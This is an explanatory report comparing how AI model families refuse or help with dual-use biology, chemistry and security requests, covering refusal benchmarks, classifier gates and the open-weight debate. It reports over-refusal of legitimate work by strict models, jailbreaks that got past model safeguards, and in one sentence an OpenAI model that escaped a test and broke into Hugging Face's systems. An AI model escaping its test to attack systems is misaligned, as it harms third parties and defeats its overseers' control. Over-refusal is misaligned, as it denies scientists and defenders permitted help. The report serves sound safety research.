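# How AI model families differ in helping with dual-use biology, chemistry and security requests

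## What dual-use requests are and how willingness to help is measured

Large language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions about infections, chemicals and software flaws. A small part of that knowledge is useful to attackers as well as to doctors, chemists and security staff, and the companies that build the models disagree about how much of it the models should share. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Other companies publish models that refuse very few requests. The same question can therefore be answered in full by one model and blocked by another.

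In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked nineteen models to plan the design of a binder, a protein that sticks tightly to a chosen target. In one version the target was EGFR, a receptor on human cells that many cancer drugs target. In another it was enterotoxin A, a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that is on a US government list of regulated agents. Both versions asked the model to pick a starting protein, design the surface that touches the target, and check that the binder does not stick to other molecules. Neither answer would hurt anyone, and a protein that binds a toxin is closer to an antidote than to a weapon. Yet in May 2026, the most permissive models refused fewer than 1% of the 141 prompts in the set, and the strictest refused about 95%.

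### Dual-use requests in three fields

A dual-use request is one whose answer helps legitimate work but could also help an attacker. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a blood pressure drug, came out of research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why its Claude models block some legitimate biology.

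Biology already has lists that help sort such requests. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). Level 1 suits harmless microbes, level 3 suits dangerous ones that people can catch by breathing them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and level 4 is for agents that often kill, such as Ebola virus. The US Federal Select Agent Program also lists pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only after registration. Weidener and colleagues used such lists to build three tiers. They class human proteins as benign; proteins from BSL-3 organisms or World Health Organization priority pathogens as borderline; and proteins from BSL-4 organisms or agents on the federal list, along with anything a protein database tags as a toxin, as dual-use. The rule is easy to apply but rather blunt, since it ties the risk to the organism and ignores the requester's purpose.

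SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, sorted prompts by the knowledge they request. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand. Models should refuse 249 of them for everyone. Another 149 cover research that models should explain to verified scientists but withhold from the public, so the right response can't be determined from the prompt text alone. The remaining 144 are harmless questions, some close to the boundary, that models should always answer.

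Dual-use questions in chemistry mostly concern explosives and precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic agents. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, while ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of mining explosives. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three schedules, based partly on how much civilian industry needs them. Chemistry has fewer test sets than biology, and SecureBio still lists it as a planned addition.

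Security requests range from analysis, the lowest level, through proofs of concept to exploits. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Analysis means explaining the flaw, in this case that a particular function handles errors badly and can write data outside its proper place in memory. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, here an input that makes PHP crash. An exploit is a working attack, and the public one for this flaw gives the attacker a command line on the targeted server.

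The middle category, proofs of concept, is the hardest to classify, because some are a long way from an attack and others are nearly one. Saebo and colleagues therefore had three security experts grade each of 430 proof-of-concept requests from 1, which only shows that the faulty code is reachable, to 4, which already achieves unauthorised access or needs only trivial changes to do so. To test the grades, they gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, finished proofs of concept and asked it to build exploits from them. Grade 4 proofs of concept raised its successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and grade 3 ones raised them from 14 to 17 out of 24. The grades therefore track how much work remains. Pairs of experts gave the same grade in only 52.5% of comparisons, but in 82.4% they fell on the same side of the line between grades 2 and 3, which the benchmark uses to separate safe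 requests from risky ones.

### Who runs the model, and what the model has learned to decline

Closed models, including the main Claude, GPT and Gemini models, are available only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are prominent open-weight families. Many people still use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may add its own filter. When Saebo and colleagues tested MiMo V2.6 Pro, another open-weight model, all ten refusals came from the host's filter. Someone who runs the model on their own machines avoids that filter. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, and the user can weaken them by modifying the parameters.

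This inner safeguard is called refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline some requests. A classifier gate is a separate filter that the provider runs around the model. It blocks or reroutes a request or an answer regardless of how the model would have responded. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described both when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and automated monitors would separately look for signs of suspicious activity. Training has since moved away from outright refusal. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

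The two layers can respond differently to the same request, and a user or tester who sees only the final refusal can't tell. SecureBio found an example while preparing its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. With the full production safeguards on, it refused every one. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all without the classifiers.

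### A classifier gate, step by step

When someone asks Claude Fable 5.1 for help with a toxicology problem, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen the request before the model answers. They also screen everything else the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that a document can therefore trigger a block even when the question is harmless. If a classifier flags anything at this stage, the model writes nothing.

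If no classifier fires, the model starts its answer while screening continues. A classifier can still stop the answer midway, in which case *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for software developers, says to discard the partial answer.

What happens after a block depends on how the person reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes by default to a weaker model, called the fallback. As of October 2026, blocked biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 went to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive security went to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. When a company calls Claude from its own software, a blocked request stops unless the company has set up a fallback in advance. The reply then carries a code for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The weaker model also has safeguards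 and may block the request a second time. The person can then apply for verified access, a programme that blocks fewer requests from users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

OpenAI handles the last step differently. According to a help page from June 2026, it pauses some GPT-5.6 answers about security or biology while an extra automated check runs. The answer then continues, or the user sees "This content can't be shown". The user can retry with a less capable model, but OpenAI does not switch models silently. After repeated flags, the extra check can apply for a time to everything the account sends. For companies that use its models through software, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and acknowledges that legitimate security research will sometimes trigger it.

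Developers also vary safeguards from model to model, so models in the same family can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 has no fallback model for biology requests, but the more capable Opus 5.5 passes dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Two products can even differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair, launched in November, as one underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong security and biology safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos.

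Some wrong blocks are deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked and called the zone of probably harmless but still blocked requests a safety margin. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, though virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed behind the gate. For security requests, Anthropic trains its classifiers on four classes:

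| Class | Examples | What the Fable 5 gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | exploit development, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) | block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
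| Benign | fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response | allow |

The second row is the awkward one. It is the daily work of many security professionals, and Anthropic says so.

### Turning refusals into numbers

The refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that a model declines or a gate blocks. Researchers measure it by sending a fixed set of prompts and labeling the responses. Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to each model, with the same short standing instruction. A panel of two or three other language models, none of which judged a model from its own company, then rated each reply on a five-step scale: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (the reply addresses a narrower or altered task), direct refusal, and no usable response. Saebo and colleagues first checked whether the provider had blocked the request or sent it to a weaker model (a fallback),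 and then looked for a marker the model was told to print when it declined on safety grounds. They count a fallback as a refusal, even though an ordinary user would still get an answer from the weaker model.

The measured refusal rate depends on which responses count as refusals. Across all replies in *RefusalBench*, direct and indirect refusals came to 30.2%. Adding unusable responses raises the figure to 31.5%, and adding partial compliance, where the model helps but leaves out substantive parts and adds warnings, raises it to 47.3%. *RefusalBench* defines a strict refusal in its methods as a direct refusal or an unusable response, but its results count direct and indirect refusals. This inconsistency barely changes the total, while partial compliance changes it much more, and a yes-or-no count hides that.

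A high refusal rate may mean that a model is careful or that it balks at the mere mention of bacteria. The difference lies in the false refusals, the refusals of requests that it should have answered. The discrimination score takes them into account:

discrimination score = refusal rate on dangerous requests − refusal rate on safe requests

One score subtracts the share of safe requests a model refuses from the share of dangerous requests it refuses, so it runs from −1 to 1. A hypothetical model that refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests and 60 of 100 safe ones scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A second model that refuses 60 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the safe ones scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The first model refuses more than twice as often overall but is much worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Weidener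 and colleagues use the statistical name Youden's J for this score and treat anything above 0.6 as high and below 0.2 as poor. Saebo and colleagues call it refusal quality and compute it as the share of safe requests answered plus the share of dangerous ones refused, minus 1, which gives the same result.

The score gives both errors the same weight, but anyone who fears a single catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer the first model, which answers 10 dangerous requests, to the second, which answers 40. Models that behave very differently can also get almost the same score. In November 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 on *CyberDualEval* and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.554, although Opus 4.8 had complied with more of the safe requests and more of the risky ones. A high score doesn't require much judgement either, since a fixed rule that answers every request for analysis and refuses every request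 for a proof of concept or an exploit would score 0.733 on that benchmark.

Scores also depend on who decided which requests were dangerous. *RefusalBench* rewards a model for helping with the EGFR binder and refusing the enterotoxin A binder, which is hard to defend as ideal behaviour. It partly addresses this problem with a separate set of fifteen prompts that openly seek to make something more harmful and offer no protective purpose. A model that answers even those can be identified as having no working safeguard.

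Refusal rates also depend on how the standing instruction is worded and when the model is tested, so a score is of little use without a model version and a date. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 prompts on five models with the standing instruction rephrased in four ways. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts within three months, after Google added service-level refusals.

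Compliance scores don't measure whether the help was any good, so a model that confidently explains the wrong flaw counts as compliant. Saebo and colleagues therefore tested the answers where they could, running each submitted attack against a vulnerable and a repaired copy of the program. Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of safe requests, but when it complied it succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. They also found twelve cases in which a provider's filter stopped a task after the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace, so a task recorded as a refusal may still have produced something useful.

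A refusal count also doesn't measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what the person could have learned from a textbook, a scanner or another model. Anthropic's classes take this into account. Finding a software flaw is low-risk dual use if other widely available models can also find it, and high-risk if they can't. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

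## Three views on whether the differences matter

A strict safeguard loses some of its value when another company releases a capable model that answers the same requests, and people disagree about how much. Anthropic and OpenAI think strict safeguards on the best closed models are worth keeping even though looser models exist. Many security professionals think these safeguards mainly slow down defenders, because attackers use something else. Several biosecurity and AI safety researchers see permissive open-weight models as the weak point, and expect little from strict closed models until developers safeguard open releases too. Some people hold parts of more than one view.

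### The case for keeping strict gates

In October 2026 Anthropic expanded verified access for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three tiers with looser classifiers. The company's generally available models block most security work because it is dual-use, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. OpenAI's identity checks are also meant to keep it from choosing its users arbitrarily, according to *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of the company's own post.

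The argument for this arrangement has five steps:

1. The text of a request rarely shows whether a defender or an attacker sent it, so a company has to help both or block both until it has checked who is asking.
2. Some attackers try the best closed models, so a gate denies them something.
3. Those models are some months ahead of anything an attacker can download.
4. Defenders who get the best models first can use those months to repair their systems.
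5. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and strengthen the gate after a failure. Nobody can do that for a model whose parameters are public.

If all five hold, a gate is worth its cost even when attackers will have an equally good model without one next year.

There is some evidence that attackers try to misuse AI models. WPLG's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. But a provider sees only the people who come to it, so no one can tell from the announcement how many attackers went elsewhere.

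The argument depends most on how many months the best closed models lead open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls this gap a "preparation time", because defenders with access to the closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months for mid-2026 models, shorter than the year before. Anthropic deliberately used such a window in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits without human help, only to chosen organisations. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September, GLM-5.3, an open-weight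 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete exploits on its own, which ended the head start.

A window helps only if defenders use it, and repairing a flaw is harder than finding it. The repair has to be written and then installed on every machine that runs the software. The lead is also worth less in biology, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer than four to seven months, whereas a software maintainer can sometimes ship a repair within days. For a dangerous pathogen, the gate would have to be justified mostly by the delay to attackers. AISI warns against applying its security results to other abilities.

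Scott Alexander relies on the same lead when he considers AI systems that try to seize control. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he puts the lead at about six months and thinks that would be enough time to warn people and plan. He is more worried about people misusing AI, since models can already hack effectively.

A gate also has to withstand attempts to get past it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they were comparing a competitor's model with their own company's. Other closed models have done worse than Claude. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the testing group FAR.AI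 found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June 2026 the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5, a Claude model, after reports of a jailbreak in its security safeguards. Supporters of gates answer that a company can repair a closed model after such a failure.

People who hold this view don't have to defend the strictest possible safeguards. Anthropic loosened its own biology safeguards in August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) and says it is working to reduce false refusals in secure programming.

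### The case against them

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives the fullest case against strict gates. Saxe is a security researcher and writes about software security only. His argument, from July, runs roughly like this:

1. A model that helps attackers break in also helps defenders find and fix bugs, often before the software ships. A new ability is therefore not harmful in itself, and what counts is who adopts it and how fast.
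2. Defenders have more to gain. They outnumber attackers, own more computing hardware and control the software under attack. They are already losing, which gives them a reason to hurry, while a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can get into any organisation it wants with older techniques.
3. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and can adapt them for attacks.
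4. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them.
5. Restricting closed models therefore takes the best tools away from defenders and very little away from attackers.

Saxe concludes that companies should make the full security abilities of their closed models widely available, drop most refusals, and back this with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response.

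Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written just after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, explains why monitoring matters. An attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record, which exposes their methods, goals and targets if investigators catch up later. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which the guards can see into every cell, and thinks the risk kept many attackers from using AI agents in the nine months before the release. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, since anyone with eight high-end chips could run it privately. Saxe therefore credits closed models with real protection, but thinks it came from the logs.

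His evidence that attackers have gained little so far is weaker than it looks. In July he concluded that the sky was not falling because threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft showed AI mostly improving existing tactics such as reconnaissance and deceptive messages. But by his own account, the first open-weight model that people widely trusted with long tasks was then about two weeks old, so threat reports could hardly have reflected its effects.

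Defenders describe the harm more concretely. In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, defines the "safety penalty" as the friction that arises when safeguards built for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. For example, if a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand. That delay can be harmful during a live attack, and attackers can avoid it by picking a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks the friction was worth accepting while closed models reasoned much better than open ones, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model that won't.

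Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In July 2026 its staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in after the safeguards of a closed US model had blocked the work. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Fortune, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue also argued that attackers respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities. The break-in shows safeguards hindering a defender, but it isn't evidence about which models criminals choose, because the attacker turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

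In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, draws a broader lesson from the same break-in. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting people. Beyond those, he would put more effort into responsible use than into making the models themselves safe, and he compares a model to a hammer, which helps or harms depending mainly on who holds it. He also thinks that a meaningful share of AI safety work now serves to stoke fear and win favourable regulation. The hammer comparison leaves out that the provider of a closed model, unlike a toolmaker, can see what customers do with its product and cut off the ones who abuse it. Saxe's whole proposal depends on providers being able to do this.

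*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes an academic version of the case, based on the economics of attack. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled people long limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to crude automated tools. An AI agent can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail. They also argue that the usual safeguards, from filtering training data to screening answers, each fail against people who run open-weight models themselves. They conclude that defenders need AI that can attack, so they can find out how attacks will happen. They would confine attacking agents to audited test networks rather than release them publicly, and pass the findings to agents that only defend. This is closer to Anthropic's vetted tiers than to Saxe's wide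 release.

Some governments seem to have accepted that attackers will get these abilities. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint call to action in June 2026. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer believe AI's offensive abilities can be kept in well-meaning hands.

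If attackers can easily switch to an open-weight model that is almost as good, as critics of gating argue, then so can defenders, and a gate harms safety only through the effort of switching. Bianco replies that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business, and that most organisations lack the skills to do so. Saxe also worries that the best open-weight models are Chinese. He does not want models under the indirect control of the Chinese government running commands on other countries' servers. He considers that risk much greater than the risk that attackers adopt American open-weight models, so he wants American companies to publish stronger ones. His *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* also warns that guardrails, and the practice of sending security questions to weaker models, make it harder for startups and independent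 researchers to build things for defenders. These groups are also likely to be the hardest for a vetting programme to check.

The case is weaker for biology. SecureBio found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, though scientists do lose time to false refusals, and SecureBio lists clinicians, students and educators among those an overcautious model could hold back. Saxe's second step also doesn't apply well to biology, because a defender can scan a program and fix it before release but can't do the same to the human body.

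### Open models as the weak point

SecureBio starts from the same fact as Saxe, that willing open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months, and comes to the opposite recommendation. It concludes that the best closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. The reasoning goes:

1. Someone who wants to cause harm needs one model that is both willing and good enough, and can ignore all the stricter ones.
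2. Some open-weight models already fit that description.
3. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't patch their copies, put a gate around them or take them back.
4. Better refusals in closed models therefore protect the public very little as long as such models keep appearing.

SecureBio wants every model, open or closed, to follow the refusal boundaries in its *BioTIER* prompts, whereas Saxe wants closed models to refuse less.

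The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI making the same point: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The most capable model may be heavily guarded, so a slightly weaker model without safeguards can be more dangerous. For example, in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the security test on it.

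Others apply the argument to plans and laws. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that nearly all the defences against AI risks proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assume that bad actors don't have the model's parameters. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open. US policy has a similar gap for now, since the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for security risks but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

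The first step assumes that an attacker can run the model. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but most individuals can't get the eight chips Saxe cites, so many people will use a hosting company, which can add a filter or close an account. These controls help against casual misuse but do much less against a criminal group with money, or against hosts that choose to serve such customers. Saxe expects an underground market for this kind of hosting.

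A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to do what this view requires. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argues that safeguards research should prioritize open-weight models, but he says in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that current protections fail after a small amount of hostile retraining. Developers can offer filters to go with open models, as the French company Mistral has done with Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images. These filters protect businesses that want them, but an attacker won't install one. The remaining option is to withhold the model, or at least its most dangerous abilities. Papadatos recommends this, saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

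Some people who see open models as the weak point would not go that far. Casper calls powerful open-weight models wonderful, terrible and inevitable in the full title of a talk. AISI warns that publishing dangerous models creates a permanent risk of misuse, but it also lists benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and rely on a model that no provider can change or withdraw, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

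### What supporters of open weights reply

Z.ai responded to its critics partly by adopting some of their methods. In August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It defended publishing them by arguing that developers of free software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed-model firms. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported this argument and the critics' reply that safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model. The two-week delay is also short compared with the months that Anthropic's chosen organisations had with Mythos Preview.

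Delangue says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

Others point to the benefits that restrictions would have blocked. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) grants that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors and could undercut American ones, but notes that a US ban on them would have denied Hugging Face the only model that helped it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi gives a reason unrelated to security, which is that having many open models leaves less power with a few companies. He also describes the commercial interests on the open side. The chip maker Nvidia profits when many companies train and run models and none is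 strong enough to design its own chips, and Hugging Face's business is hosting models. Delangue's testimony therefore deserves the same caution as Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, has argued for open models the longest and then examined his own record. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators warned that the world's software would not be ready for an open version. Lambert replied with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, although he admitted that this case was harder than earlier scares about open models. He wrote that the backlash combined too many unknowns into one broad policy that could leave defenders less ready.

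In early October he went further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger. By the time he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had reached the level that had caused the alarm, its parameters had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He added that his opponents had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

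Later in October, researchers disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, including one in PHP, and people began to speak of "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

Lambert largely stands by his earlier position, but says he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He still thinks warnings of disaster were exaggerated, and quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He also still argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

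He retracts the word "fine". He now says the software industry faces an expensive, forced change in how it works, and that people who had not expected a turbulent period would find "fine" too mild. He gives more credit to the AI safety researchers who had described a new era of instability in measured terms.

October is a poor test of Lambert's original claim. Several groups found the PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They had planned to distribute the repair before announcing the flaw, but news of it leaked more than six hours early. A wave of disclosures also partly reflects the work of defenders, who report the flaws they find. Lambert's prediction was about harm from open-weight models, so the useful evidence would be attacks that investigators can trace to one. The month does support Saxe's view that defenders can use strong closed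 models to find bugs first. It also shows how little time they may have once the news is out.

### Shared ground and disputed questions

People in all three camps accept that open-weight models trail closed ones by months, not years, that nobody can recall published parameters, and that defenders need strong models. Anthropic has built a programme for defenders, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. Even Ng wants models to refuse some requests, and even Saxe wants providers to monitor their users. For closed models, the dispute is mostly about who should have to prove their identity before getting full help, and for open-weight models, it is about whether some abilities are too dangerous to publish.

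The remaining disagreement comes down to five questions, each of which has an answer that would help one camp more than the others:

| Question | Would favour strict gates | Would favour looser gates | Would favour securing open models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the gaps? | Strict models block most dangerous requests and few safe ones | Strict models block much legitimate work | Open-weight models answer dangerous requests that closed ones refuse |
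| What causes them? | Gates stop requests that refusal training lets through | Crude filters cause most false refusals | Open-weight developers could train in more caution and choose not to |
| How capable are the willing models? | They trail by long enough for defenders to prepare | They already match closed models on most attack tasks | They can do serious damage even though they trail |
| How much does a willing answer add? | A lot, but only if it comes from the best models | Little for attackers and much for defenders | A lot, even from models that trail the best |
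| Who is displaced? | Attackers lose time or give up, and vetted users get through | Defenders lose time, and attackers switch at once | Attackers move to open-weight models, where no provider sees them |

The answers may differ by field. Strict gates could turn out to be right for biology and wrong for software, which is easy to miss when most of the debate's examples come from software.

The remedy depends on what causes the differences. If the main cause is classifier gates, open-weight developers have little to copy, since a gate stays with the company that runs the model. If it is refusal training, they could copy it, though users could later remove it. If it is national policy, a developer's good intentions may matter less than what its government asks for.

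The camps give similar estimates of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in capability, but they draw different conclusions. AISI estimates four to seven months for security tasks, SecureBio about four months in general, and Alexander about six. AISI treats the gap as a short but useful warning, while SecureBio treats it as a reason to doubt that safeguards on closed models do much. Both can be right, since four months is plenty for a company that repairs software in days but far too little for a hospital with old equipment. An average lag also hides differences between the steps of an attack. An open-weight model might be a year behind on one step and level on all the others, and that step could decide whether the attack succeeds.

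Security experts disagree about what a model's answer adds. Saxe thinks skilled attackers gain little because they can already break in. Zhuo and colleagues expect harm from the volume of attacks, as agents make it profitable to attack small targets that skilled people never bothered with. Evidence that skilled attackers gain nothing would therefore not settle the matter. In biology, the concern is more often that a model will help novices do work they could not have done alone, so a test has to compare people with and without a model on the same task.

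Displacement is the hardest of the five to observe. A provider can count its refusals, but it can't track the people it refused once they turn to another model. Defenders who switch often say so publicly, as Hugging Face did, while attackers have good reason not to. The public record will therefore tend to contain more displaced defenders than attackers, whatever the true proportions are.

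## Biology: which models help, which refuse, and how well they tell safe from dangerous

The dispute over strict safeguards depends partly on how differently the models behave, which has been measured best in biology. Three benchmarks of biology refusals, published between May and July 2026, all show very large differences between models on dangerous requests. Their results on harmless requests seem to contradict each other, since SecureBio found almost no false refusals in most models while the other two teams found many. Much of this contradiction is explained by differences in what each team counted as harmless.

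### Three ways to test a model

In May, Weidener and colleagues gave nineteen models the 141 *RefusalBench* prompts, which form 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same task to a human, a borderline and a dual-use protein, so if a model helps with the human protein and refuses the other two, the target is the likely reason. The tasks range from predicting a protein's shape to redesigning an enzyme, and a few require only computer scripts.

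*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on SecureBio's 542 prompts between April and June. Each model received every prompt ten times, as a single message and without tools. Three language models then judged whether each reply contained the information the user had asked for. A partial answer with warnings therefore counts as an answer, and a reply with only general background counts as a refusal.

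*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that can open files and run programs. Of its 107 tasks, 61 are routine ones adapted from published biology papers. In one, the agent designs small proteins that stick to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 are fictional projects with a hazard hidden in the data. For example, a user asks how to produce and purify a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is a toxin. The paper covers sixteen configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and none were open-weight.

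| | *RefusalBench* | *BioTIER* | *BioSecBench-Refusal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests counted as harmless | Protein design with a human target | Textbook and laboratory questions, some close to risky topics | Analyses from published research, including work on toxins and pathogens |
| Requests counted as dangerous | The same designs with a toxin or a highly regulated pathogen as the target | Questions that specialists would not answer for the general public | Fictional projects with a hazard hidden in the data |
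| Share of harmless requests refused | 0% to 92% | 0% to 24% | 7% to 74% |
| Share of dangerous requests refused | 0% to 100% | 6% to 96% | 1% to 62% |

### Dangerous requests

Across all three *RefusalBench* tiers, refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Weidener and colleagues give this range in their abstract and their table of results by model, but one sentence in their results section gives 0.6% to 94.9%. The rates below come from the table, which is the better source because it breaks down each model's rate by tier.

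The four Claude models refused every request with a dual-use target. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of them, GPT-5.5 refused 87.7%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7%. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1%, and the other eleven models refused 17% or less.

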